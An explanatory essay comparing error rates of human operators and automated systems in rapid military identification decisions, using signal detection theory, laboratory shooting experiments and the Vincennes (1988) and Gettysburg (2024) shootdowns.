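# Comparing the failure rates of automated systems and human operators in high-tempo military decisions

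## What a failure rate is, and who is being compared

Military operators sometimes have only minutes or seconds to decide whether a radar contact is an enemy aircraft, whether a missile warning is genuine, or whether to fire. Machines have played a part in these decisions since the invention of radar, and some defensive weapons can detect, select and fire on a target without a person choosing it. Arguments about how much to delegate to such weapons usually rest on a claim about failure rates. Some argue that people under pressure err so often that a machine would do better, while others argue that machines make errors a person would have caught. The evidence for both claims is scattered across accident inquiries, laboratory experiments and weapons trials, which rarely measure the same thing.

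### One aircraft, four outcomes

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an approaching aircraft, and the crew have a few minutes to decide whether it is an attacker or an airliner. Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarised a series of studies of how US Navy personnel make this judgement. The participants had on average three and a half years of air-defence experience at sea, in the control rooms of ships with Aegis, the Navy's system of linked radars, computers and missiles. The studies identified 18 cues to an aircraft's intentions, of which participants typically used between 6 and 13. The six that carried the most weight were the aircraft's origin, its response to a coded radio query, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a civilian air route, and the kind of radar signals it was emitting.

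Participants seemed to guess the type of aircraft first and then check the cues against how that type should behave. When a cue did not fit, the researchers found no sign that participants switched to a different guess. In about 36% of these cases, participants explained the cue in a way that let them keep their first guess. They do this work in a room with more than 20 consoles, while monitoring voice messages and preparing reports.

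The crew's judgement has four possible results. If the aircraft is hostile, calling it hostile is a hit, and calling it harmless or deciding too late to act is a miss. If the aircraft is harmless, calling it hostile is a false alarm, and calling it harmless is a correct rejection. US Navy crews made both kinds of error in the late 1980s. The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat, and the crew of the USS Stark failed to recognise a real threat.

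A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which that failure could have happened (the denominator). The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of hostile aircraft encountered, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless aircraft encountered. Dividing the same false alarms by all the aircraft the crew called hostile, or by days at sea, would give quite different figures. The choice of denominator matters a good deal for the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

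In combat, the denominator of a failure rate is often harder to find than the numerator, because a shootdown leads to an inquiry but nobody writes a report on an airliner that a crew rightly ignored. Medicine has a milder form of this problem. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, point out that surgeons and pathologists mostly verify the cases that a test has already flagged, so finding out the truth about the rest takes years of follow-up. Their paper treats "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" as a diagnostic question like any other, which a person, a device or a combination of the two may answer.

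Calculating a failure rate also requires independent knowledge of what the object really was. Liebhaber and Feher describe a rule-based algorithm, built to imitate the crews' reasoning, whose threat ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced air-defence staff. This correlation measures only how closely the algorithm agreed with the staff. An algorithm that copied the experts perfectly would also copy their mistakes, and doing so would raise the correlation.

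### Ability and caution

Two observers with the same ability can have very different error rates. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from engineering, explains why. It treats all the evidence about an aircraft as a single score, higher for more threatening. Liebhaber and Feher's algorithm does roughly this. Near a coast, it adds 0.2 to the threat rating for a speed of 250 knots and 1.8 for 500 knots. Hostile aircraft tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap because some attackers fly like airliners and some airliners stray off course. Each observer picks a cut-off, called the decision threshold, and calls everything above it hostile. As long as the scores overlap, any cut-off will miss some hostile aircraft, flag some harmless ones, or both.

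Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average hostile score and the average harmless score, in units of the standard deviation of the scores. If both spreads are bell curves of equal width, it follows directly from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Take an observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms. The z values are about +1 and −1, so d' is 2. A second observer has 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms, with z values of 0 and −2, so d' is again 2. The second observer misses half the attackers, against about one in six for the first, and wrongly accuses one-seventh as many harmless aircraft. Neither is better at telling the two apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a third point on the same scale: with d'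 still at 2, a laxer threshold yields 93.3% hits and 30.9% false alarms.

A hit rate or a percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of ability on its own, because both change when the threshold moves. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is that their threshold drifts while their sensitivity stays the same, so remedies aimed at sensitivity would fail. If a machine detected more targets than a human crew in a test, and the report doesn't give both false-alarm rates, the machine may simply have had a laxer threshold.

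The formula for d' assumes those equal bell curves, which can be hard to check in real operations. Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers cannot test the assumption, and they regard the equal widths as particularly suspect. Graded answers can test it, and a machine that outputs a score already provides them. An engineer can rerun the same recorded data at every threshold and plot hits against false alarms along the whole curve. A crew in combat makes one decision per aircraft, at whatever level of caution they had that day. Even a well-documented comparison will therefore tend to have a whole curve for the machine and only a single point for the people.

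### When hostile contacts are rare

Intuition is most likely to go wrong about the base rate, the share of all contacts that are hostile. Suppose there are 10,000 contacts, 10 of them hostile, and a classifier that flags 99% of hostile contacts and 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag 9.9 of the 10 hostile contacts and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 10 of its roughly 110 alarms will be real, so a crew that fired on every alarm would be wrong roughly ten times out of eleven. With 5,000 hostile and 5,000 harmless contacts, the same classifier would be right in 99% of its alarms.

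Here are the observers from above on the same 10,000 contacts:

| Observer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hostile contacts caught (of 10) | Harmless contacts flagged (of 9,990) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 2, lax | 93.3% | 30.9% | 9.3 | about 3,080 | 0.3% |
| d' = 2, neutral | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | about 1,600 | 0.5% |
| d' = 2, strict | 50% | 2.3% | 5 | about 230 | 2% |
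| Classifier with d' = 4.65 | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | about 100 | 9% |

Similar calculations have been done for luggage scanners and lie detectors. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a scanner with 95% hits and 5% false alarms would, in ordinary use, produce about 5 million false alarms for each bomb it found. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) has a table for 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. With a lenient threshold, the lie detector flags 1,606 people, 8 of them spies. With a strict one, it flags 41, of whom 2 are spies. The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Clearing all 10,000 employees without a test would score higher on that measure, at 99.9%.

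Where, then, should the threshold go? Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The cheapest policy on average is to call a contact hostile only when the evidence is likelier to come from a hostile contact than from a harmless one by at least this factor:

(harmless contacts ÷ hostile contacts) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If there are 999 harmless contacts for each hostile one, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the factor is 999. An observer with d' of 2 who followed that rule would catch fewer than 1 in 100 attackers, because the evidence would rarely be strong enough. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the factor drops to about 10, and the same observer would catch 44% of attackers while flagging 1.6% of harmless contacts. A ship's captain who fears losing the ship and an air-traffic authority that fears losing an airliner could agree on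 every fact and still want different thresholds. Swets and colleagues report that purchasers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate but no false-alarm rate, and that officials came to ask whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in twenty was true.

Armed forces address the base-rate problem partly with IFF, short for identification friend or foe. A radar operator sends a coded radio query, and a transponder (an automatic radio responder) on a friendly aircraft sends back the right reply. Radar created the need for IFF because it could find an aircraft at night or through cloud but couldn't show whose it was. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) stressed that query-and-reply systems identify only friends. A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't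 reply may be an enemy, a friend whose transponder has failed, or an ally without compatible equipment.

The chance that an aircraft with a silent transponder is an enemy depends on the proportion of enemy aircraft in the sky. Suppose 1,000 aircraft are flying, 990 of them friendly, and a hypothetical 3% of the friendly transponders do not answer. About 30 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy aircraft are then silent, so a silent aircraft is three times as likely to be a friend as an enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly concluded that in wars where one side has overwhelming air superiority, failure to answer would probably not justify firing. Commanders can raise the proportion of enemies in a strip of airspace by barring friendly aircraft from it. An unknown aircraft there is then much more likely to be an enemy, provided that friendly pilots keep out.

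### Whose error is it?

The phrase "human against machine" suggests two contestants. Military systems come in at least four arrangements:

- A person alone, such as a lookout who identifies an aircraft by eye. The person makes every error.
- A machine alone, which detects, selects and fires once someone has switched it on. The errors are the machine's, though people wrote its rules and chose where to use it.
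- A person advised by a machine. Software labels the contact and the person decides, so there is one error rate for the label and another for the decision.
- A machine supervised by a person who can stop it. The machine will fire unless the person intervenes.

A person who uses the software as an adviser can correct it in both directions, by rejecting a false alarm or by spotting an attacker that it missed. A supervisor with only a veto can cancel false alarms and, by mistake, hits, but cannot correct a miss. If the earlier classifier, with 99% hits and 1% false alarms, has a supervisor who cancels nine out of ten false alarms but also one out of ten hits, together they have 89% hits and 0.1% false alarms. On the 10,000 contacts, that leaves about 9 real alarms and 10 false ones, compared with 10 and 100 for the classifier alone. On the equal-bell-curve model, a stricter threshold in the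 machine would have reached the same 0.1% with 94% hits and no supervisor. The model should be treated with caution this far out in the tails, but a fall in false alarms after someone adds a human check does not by itself show that the person can see anything the machine cannot.

Purely human performance is also hard to find on a modern warship. At least three of the six cues that mattered most to the Aegis crews (the IFF reply, the altitude and the radar signature) reach them through electronics. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, divide such work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and designers can automate each stage to any degree. The human side of a comparison is often a person deciding on information that a machine has gathered and partly analysed. The machine side often includes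 an operator ready to intervene. When Douer and Meyer wrote, US policy allowed supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets only in local defence, for instance of bases and ships. The comparison is therefore frequently between an advised person and a supervised machine, and a difference in their failure rates may be due as much to the display or the time allowed for a veto as to who nominally decides.

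Douer and Meyer used information theory to estimate how much of the outcome depends on the human in a system that combines a person and a machine. When they analyzed an autonomous weapon, the human share was often low, even when the designers had given the person major functions. Their model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of how well the person and the machine each perform. It also leaves out timing, which is a large omission for high-tempo decisions. The direction of their result is still plausible, because someone whose only source of information is the machine can do little except pass on its errors. A tally of "human error" would then mostly count errors made by the software.

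The remedy is to count separately how often the machine was wrong, how often the person was wrong when the machine was right, how often the person was wrong when the machine was wrong, and how often the pair produced a bad result. In *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) sorted existing measures into those for the human, the machine and the team, and found no commonly agreed set.

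### What haste does

Any observer who gathers evidence over time can trade speed for accuracy. Suppose a single radar sweep separates hostile from harmless aircraft with a sensitivity (d') of 1, and each sweep brings independent evidence of the same quality. Sensitivity then grows with the square root of the number of sweeps, so four sweeps give a d' of 2. With a neutral threshold, an observer is right 69% of the time after one sweep and 84% of the time after four, but the aircraft keeps approaching during the wait. An observer short of time can also move the threshold. A crew who expect an attack, for example, may start calling doubtful contacts hostile, which produces more hits and more false alarms but doesn't improve sensitivity.

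A high tempo strains a person's attention and a program's computing power. A person must divide their attention among all the contacts, voice messages and reports, so each extra aircraft takes time from the others. Under time pressure, people look at fewer cues and start with those that seem most important. Software with enough computing power applies the same checks to the fortieth contact as to the first. Swets and colleagues, writing about X-ray images, say that computers are more persistent in examining every relevant feature, while human readers tend to stop after finding a few striking ones. A person can use extra minutes to phone another ship or question the first guess, but a fixed program benefits only if new data arrive in that time.

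Machines can also fail under load. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that in large battles with many possible targets, identification data passing from higher command to individual missile batteries could saturate the networks and arrive late. Deciding in milliseconds does not make a program more accurate if its data is out of date. High tempo can also make a supervised system effectively autonomous, as when a supervisor needs ten seconds to judge a target but has only three before the weapon fires. An error rate for people, with or without machines, therefore means little unless it is reported with the time they had and the number of contacts they were handling at once.

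## How often people err under time pressure in experiments

Human error rates are easiest to calculate from experiments, because the experimenter knows which targets are hostile, how long each person had to decide and how many chances for error there were. Published false-alarm rates for people working without a machine's advice range from under 4% to nearly 50%, and much of that spread seems to come from how the experimenters set up the task.

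### Shooting the wrong person

In *Heart rate of fire*, Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024) put 18 volunteers from the area around a US Air Force base through 32 filmed scenarios on the US Marine Corps' standard shooting simulator. The volunteers fired an infrared beam from a converted M4 rifle at a screen 15 feet away. Scenarios lasted about 43 seconds, but volunteers fired their first shot 1.5 to 2 seconds, on average, after someone hostile appeared. The 21 "shoot" scenarios contained an immediate threat, the 7 "don't-shoot" scenarios contained none, and in the 4 "fluid hostility" scenarios someone who at first looked harmless became a threat. Counting only scenarios that included a harmless person, volunteers fired on a harmless person in 20.3% of the shoot scenarios, 20.8% of the don't-shoot scenarios and 5.9% of the fluid hostility scenarios.

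Biggs and colleagues print the first of those figures as 44 out of 173, which would be 25.4%, but the denominator should be 217. Their test covered 410 scenarios, of which 125 were don't-shoot and 68 were fluid, leaving 217 shoot scenarios. The percentage is right, since 44 out of 217 is 20.3%, and 173 is the number of shoot scenarios without a false alarm.

The false-alarm rate depends on the denominator here too. The 74 scenarios with a false alarm were 18% of all those with a harmless person present, but 25% of those in which the volunteer fired at least once. The rate per harmless person would be about 12% if no scenario had more than one victim. The count does not separate bad aim from bad judgement, since a stray round aimed at an enemy may hit a bystander. The don't-shoot scenarios had no enemy to aim at, so their 20.8% rate is the clearest estimate of mistaken identity. The low rate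 for fluid scenarios is based on four errors in four films, and may reflect those films more than that type of situation.

Biggs and colleagues made firing the correct response in 78% of the scenarios so that it would become a habit. Other researchers have studied this kind of habit with the sustained attention to response task, a computer test in which digits flash about once a second and the person must press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. After a long run of presses, people often press for the 3 as well.

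Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, turned this test into a room-clearing exercise. Seven students with little or no experience of firearms carried infrared guns through one floor of a building, where they met research assistants who pointed guns at them and fired after about a second. Those wearing hats were enemies, and the rest were friends. The students fired at every enemy. They also shot 3.6% of the friends when 11% of the people they met were enemies, 4.8% when 50% were, and 23.5% when 89% were.

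These percentages rest on very few errors. Each student had 36 encounters per condition, with about 32 friends in the first condition and 4 in the last. Together, the seven students shot roughly eight friends when friends were common and six or seven when friends were rare. Because there were far fewer friends in the last condition, the chance that any given friend would be shot rose more than sixfold. In a second experiment, 13 people stood still while the targets appeared. Friendly fire again increased when enemies were more common, and the people who fired fastest at enemies were more likely to shoot friends. *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2016) reports that, in a computer version with 30 people, responses got faster as the share of targets rose from 50% to 95%.

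Trained soldiers make the same mistake with live ammunition. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (2017), Head, Tenan and colleagues had 20 US infantry soldiers fire from a foxhole at silhouettes that popped up for 0.6 seconds. White lines on each silhouette showed whether to shoot, and 80% were targets. The soldiers' false-alarm rate was 32% after they watched a documentary about trains and 48% after 49 minutes of the digit test. They failed to fire at 6–7% of real targets in both cases. The rise in false alarms is a 50% increase, though Head and colleagues report it as 33%. Their count also includes shots fired in the 2.5 seconds between silhouettes, so some errors may have been late shots.

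People in these experiments may have lost the ability to tell friend from enemy, or they may have lowered their threshold for firing, which would be reasonable when most contacts are hostile. Wilson and colleagues instead attribute the errors to a failure of motor control, in which the movement starts before the person can stop it after many shots in a row. A rival theory is that attention drifts and the person never registers what the target is, but Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) dispute this in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*.

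The room-clearing data cannot show whether sensitivity (d') changed, because nobody missed an enemy and d' has no finite value when the hit rate is 100%. A rough calculation from the infantry group averages gives a d' of about 2.0 after the documentary and 1.5 after the digit test, so the tired soldiers seem to have become worse at discriminating, as well as readier to fire. "Discriminating" here covers looking, deciding and holding fire.

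### When haste causes misses

Haste mostly produces false alarms on a rifle range, but misses in other tasks. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 novices to look for a gun or knife in X-ray images of bags, half of which contained one. After a glimpse of the whole image, participants could see only a small part of it at a time, through a window they moved with a mouse. Those with 10 seconds per bag were right 90.4% of the time, and those with 5 seconds 83.7%. Sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96. The published averages imply that misses rose from about 6% to 15%, while false alarms rose only from about 13.5% to 17.5%.

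These averages include trials in which an automated aid indicated whether a bag was dangerous. The aid did not help, as people were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. The aid alone was right only 85% of the time, less often than people working without it. Having less time reduced people's accuracy by about the same amount with or without the aid, so the comparison between 5 and 10 seconds still holds.

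The scoring rules may explain part of the rise in misses. If time ran out before a participant answered, the experimenters scored the answer as "no weapon", and the participants knew this. Hurried participants also searched less of the image before declaring a bag safe, and they relied more on habit. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Participants with 5 seconds found those weapons 4.8 percentage points more often than weapons elsewhere, while participants with 10 seconds found both equally often.

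In *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions* (Xue, Zhang and Zhang, 2022), 30 aviation students monitored two simulated drones, an aircraft's flight settings and a radar screen. Without a time limit, the students noticed every event, so all their errors were wrong judgements or wrong actions. With limits of 2 to 4 seconds, the overall error rate rose, and unnoticed events made up more than half of the errors. The error rate rose most, by 35%, in the easiest tasks, in which an alarm light and an arrow showed what to do. Those tasks also had the shortest limit, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to time alone.

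The kind of error that haste produces probably depends on what happens if the person does nothing. A soldier who has just fired at eight targets has to make an effort not to fire at the ninth, whereas a screener who runs out of time lets the bag through. A warship that fires only on human command does not fire while its crew are undecided, so haste could easily lead to missed threats unless the crew already expect an attack.

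### More contacts in the same two minutes

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, measured the effect of workload on a task closer to air defence. Members of the public sat at a simulated radar screen and had two minutes to label 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects as hostile or not. They clicked on each object to see its speed, altitude, IFF reply and other attributes, then followed a decision tree. The tree is imperfect, so someone who followed it perfectly would get 87% hits and 4.6% false alarms. In earlier trials people had taken 9 to 15 seconds per object, so many participants could not finish 12 or 15.

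The software labelled the unfinished objects at random, which had a large effect on the scores. Kaza and colleagues found that the measured rates stayed within about 10 percentage points of a very simple model. In the model, a person takes 12 seconds per object, classifies ten of them by following the tree perfectly, and leaves the rest to a coin toss. Its hit rate is 87% for 6 or 9 objects, 81% for 12 and 75% for 15. Its false-alarm rate goes from 4.6% to 12% and then 20%. All of this decline comes from the coin. With a different rule for the five unfinished objects out of 15, the same model gives very different rates:

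| Label given to the five unfinished objects | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by coin toss | 75% | 20% |
| All harmless | 58% | 3% |
| All hostile | 91% | 36% |

The person has done the same work in each row. A published "human error rate" at high workload can therefore depend largely on how undecided cases are counted, and anyone comparing it with a machine's rate needs to know how that was done. Kaza and colleagues also discarded 10 of their 28 participants for finishing less than 55% of the tasks. This removed some of the people whom the workload affected most, though it may be sensible for tuning a system meant for competent operators.

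Extra workload doesn't always increase the same kind of error. Edgar (2020), in *Real life does not always get in the way*, compares two experiments that added the same verbal memory task to people's main task. Munnik and colleagues found no increase in friendly fire, but their participants became worse at shooting critical targets. Head and Helton, using the sustained attention task, found that people responded wrongly to more non-targets.

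### Navy teams and scenarios without a right answer

The US Navy's programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which followed the Vincennes shootdown, came much closer to real air defence, but its early results contain no error rate. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe pilot sessions with ten teams in a six-station simulation of an Aegis ship's combat centre. Each team worked through three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf, where 120 to 180 simultaneous background contacts are not unusual. In each, one or more contacts of uncertain origin approached and ignored warnings.

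Observers reported 148 errors. The most common was losing the tactical picture, the team's shared understanding of which contact was which and what each was doing (33 cases). The next most common were failing to act on messages from within the team (21) and being slow to detect or respond to a contact of interest (15). Only nine were failures to respond as the rules of engagement required. In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number in place of a hostile one's.

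That is about five errors per team per scenario, but it isn't a failure rate, because the tally doesn't include the number of opportunities for each kind of error. It also can't be used to count misses or false alarms, because the scenarios ended with the aircraft flying away, as often happens at sea, so there was no correct answer about its intentions. Hutchins and Kowalski thought it would have been very effective to turn the ship and see whether the aircraft followed. Only one of the ten teams did this, but the researchers did not feel able to mark the other nine down.

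The TADMUS tally mixes the errors of officers, support staff and equipment, and some of these errors had little to do with anyone's judgement. Hutchins and Kowalski attributed a few types of error to the artificial setting, and planned more training on the workstations. Late information from support staff also hindered commanders. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) concluded after later baseline tests that existing systems did not serve experienced decision makers well.

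### What carries over to combat

The experiments give no reliable estimate of how much training reduces errors, because none of them gave the same task to novices and experts. Students' error rates therefore can't be treated as an upper limit for trained crews. The infantry soldiers' error rate of 32% was higher than the 23.5% of the students in the room-clearing exercise, but this doesn't show that training makes people worse, because reading white lines in 0.6 seconds is harder than spotting a hat.

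The share of hostile targets is a bigger obstacle to applying these error rates to warships. It was half in the luggage experiment and about 80% on the infantry range, whereas most contacts near a warship in peacetime are harmless. A crew that mistook 20% of 150 harmless contacts for attackers would believe that 30 attackers were approaching at once, and no crew could work like that. Real crews usually have minutes per contact and expect most traffic to be harmless. The closest match among the shooting experiments is the room-clearing condition with 11% enemies, which had a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, but even there every friend pointed a gun at the student.

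The volunteers in the shooting simulator felt little fear, and their heart rates were only about 13 beats per minute above their resting level. The soldiers in *Effects of overnight military training and acute battle stress* faced conditions somewhat closer to combat, fighting through mock buildings against opponents whose pistols fired marking rounds that could hurt. Mortal danger might make people fire sooner or freeze, and researchers cannot learn which from a simulator.

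The laboratory tasks also had clear answers. Anyone who looked long enough could see the hat, the lines or the knife, so the errors were mostly slips and unfinished searches. In combat, the evidence may be misleading. The radar-screen experiment included some of this difficulty, since a participant who applied its decision tree perfectly would still miss 13% of hostile objects.

There is no single human error rate to compare with a machine's. Someone could make a machine look good by citing the tired infantrymen's 48%, or bad by citing the students' 3.6%. Both figures are genuine, but neither shows how a machine would have done with the same targets, time limit and rule for undecided cases.

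## Two Aegis cruisers: the shootdowns of 1988 and 2024

In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024 the Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class with a later version of the same combat system, shot down a US Navy jet that was about to land on the carrier the cruiser was protecting. In both cases investigators knew what the aircraft was and could compare what the equipment had registered with what the crew believed. In its public explanations of both shootdowns, the Navy focused on the people involved. That fits the Vincennes fairly well but the Gettysburg much less well, because its crew were relying on identification equipment that had been failing for weeks.

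### What Aegis does by itself

The Aegis radar finds and follows aircraft automatically. Computers give each contact a track number, send the tracks to other ships and display them in the combat information center, where officers direct the ship in battle. Identifying contacts remains largely the crew's job. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. On the Vincennes, one sailor read the aircraft's IFF replies, others followed its course and height, an air-defence officer used their reports to advise the captain, and the captain turned a key to release the missiles.

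The captain and his senior officers watched four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed a map with each contact's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. To find the altitude, someone had to look at a small read-out on an individual console.

At least one safeguard on today's ships is automatic. According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog commentary on the Gettysburg case, the ship sends a coded IFF query called Mode 5 before any missile launch, and the missile system blocks the launch if the right reply comes back. A fault in the aircraft's transponder or the ship's receiver would therefore remove the safeguard, possibly without anyone noticing.

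### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian airliners shared with fighters. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there the week before, and US intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his team reconstructed the flight from take-off at 06:47 GMT:

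- **06:47.** The ship's radar detects the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet.
- **06:49.** The crew begin radio warnings on the military emergency frequency, and a minute later on the civil one.
- **06:50.** A sailor reads an IFF code that Iranian F-14s had used, and announces an F-14.
- **06:51.** With the aircraft 28 miles away, Captain Will Rogers tells his superior that he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns back. The superior agrees, but tells him to warn it first.
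- **06:52.** The aircraft passes the 20-mile point. Rogers holds fire because the ship has detected no radar signals from it that would confirm a fighter.
- **06:54:05.** Rogers turns the key. Two missiles leave 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, 8 miles from the ship.

The crew had just over seven minutes between detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of the contact for about four of those minutes. General George Crist, who led American forces in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, put the real decision window at less than a minute, once the aircraft came within ten miles. During the same few minutes, Rogers was directing a gun battle. One of his two guns had jammed, and the ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear.

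Aegis had recorded the radar tracks, the IFF replies and every button the operators pressed. Navy analysts compared these tapes with the crew's testimony:

| | What the ship's system recorded | What the captain was told |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Mode III, code 6760, from take-off to impact | A code indicating an Iranian military aircraft |
| Altitude | Climbing all the way, to 13,500 feet | Descending |
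| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles off the centre line | Off its route and moving into an attack position |
| Radar signals from the aircraft | None | None |

Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III. The sailor who announced an F-14 had seen a Mode II reply, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment. He had set his IFF console to listen for replies from the area around the airfield, and he had to move this listening window by hand to follow the aircraft as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far, and Crist thought it plausible that the console had picked up a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The reply appeared only once. The sailor attributed it to the wrong aircraft, but the console's design made that mistake easy to make.

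The altitude error is harder to blame on the equipment. A petty officer responsible for updating the tactical picture repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, while the read-out at his own station would have shown it climbing. Three other crew members supported him, though perhaps not independently. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the reports on. He could have checked them on his console, but told investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

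### Stress, expectation and the critics

Fogarty could not use the tapes to explain the altitude reports, so he sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is certain that an attack is under way may reject contradictory information or misperceive it so that it fits. The petty officer had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14, and fighters that attack ships often descend. In a milder version of this, the Navy personnel whom Liebhaber and Feher later studied sometimes explained away cues that did not fit their first guess.

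The two senior officers who endorsed the U.S. Department of Defense report disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one item determined the captain's decision, because it reached him only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Crowe also argued that the F-14 label was not critical, because without it the crew would have kept treating the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile".

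That label came from standing instructions to mark every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude reading would probably not have saved the airliner. The threshold for firing was so low that an aircraft could meet it by approaching from Iran during a battle without answering the radio. Crist ordered the instructions corrected.

Critics objected that stress was too narrow an explanation, and a June 1992 thesis, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, examined organisational and contextual factors instead. Fogarty's inquiry had found several of these. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in the post normally responsible for double-checking the reports. The radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The ship also pointed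 its fire-control radar at the airliner as a warning, but airliners carry no equipment to detect such radar.

Sources also disagree about the warnings and the captain's conduct. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* cites a finding by the International Civil Aviation Organization that the ship's calls went out on the wrong frequency. Fogarty counted five warnings on the military frequency and four on the civil one, so by his count the objection applies to only some of them. The volunteer-edited Military Wiki's *Iran Air Flight 655* reports that other analysts blamed Rogers and his superiors for reckless and aggressive behaviour. Stress may explain why one tired petty officer misread a number, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody else in the room caught the mistake.

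Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported at the time that the leaked findings blamed the operators and cleared Aegis. Crowe agreed that the system had worked as designed and that its data were accurate, but he wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays and test operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and no officer or sailor faced discipline.

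"Human error" is still a reasonable description, because the correct altitude and the airliner's real IFF code were both available on the ship, and people who could have looked at them reported something else. But the phrase leaves out the screens and the console, which made the errors easier to make.

### Gettysburg and the faults nobody passed on

The Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group. On 21 December 2024, when the cruiser had been in the Red Sea for only three days, the group launched its first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

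Two systems should have told the crew which aircraft were American: IFF and Link 16, a radio network over which ships and aircraft exchange their positions and other tactical data. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy's investigation, describes faults in both. Link 16 had been noticeably degraded for weeks. The IFF system intermittently displayed out-of-date replies, failed to display Mode 5 replies, and failed to match replies with the tracks that the ships share. An E-2D aircraft keeping a radar watch from above also had radar trouble. The Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing the missiles.

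Marine Corps Times adds that Link 16 was completely down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT. The crew lost track of the returning aircraft and came to believe they had all landed. The watch had also changed, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. They saw the incoming jets as unknown contacts. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were both working.

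This belief made a missing reply seem like stronger evidence of a missile than it was. The real failure rate isn't public, so both percentages in this example are invented. Suppose that an enemy missile never answers an IFF query, and that a friendly jet fails to answer 3% of the time when the equipment works. Silence is then about 33 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the ship is losing half of all friendly replies, silence is only twice as likely from the missile. A crew that knew of the fault should have treated silence as very weak evidence, but the crew on watch didn't know of it and had just been under missile attack.

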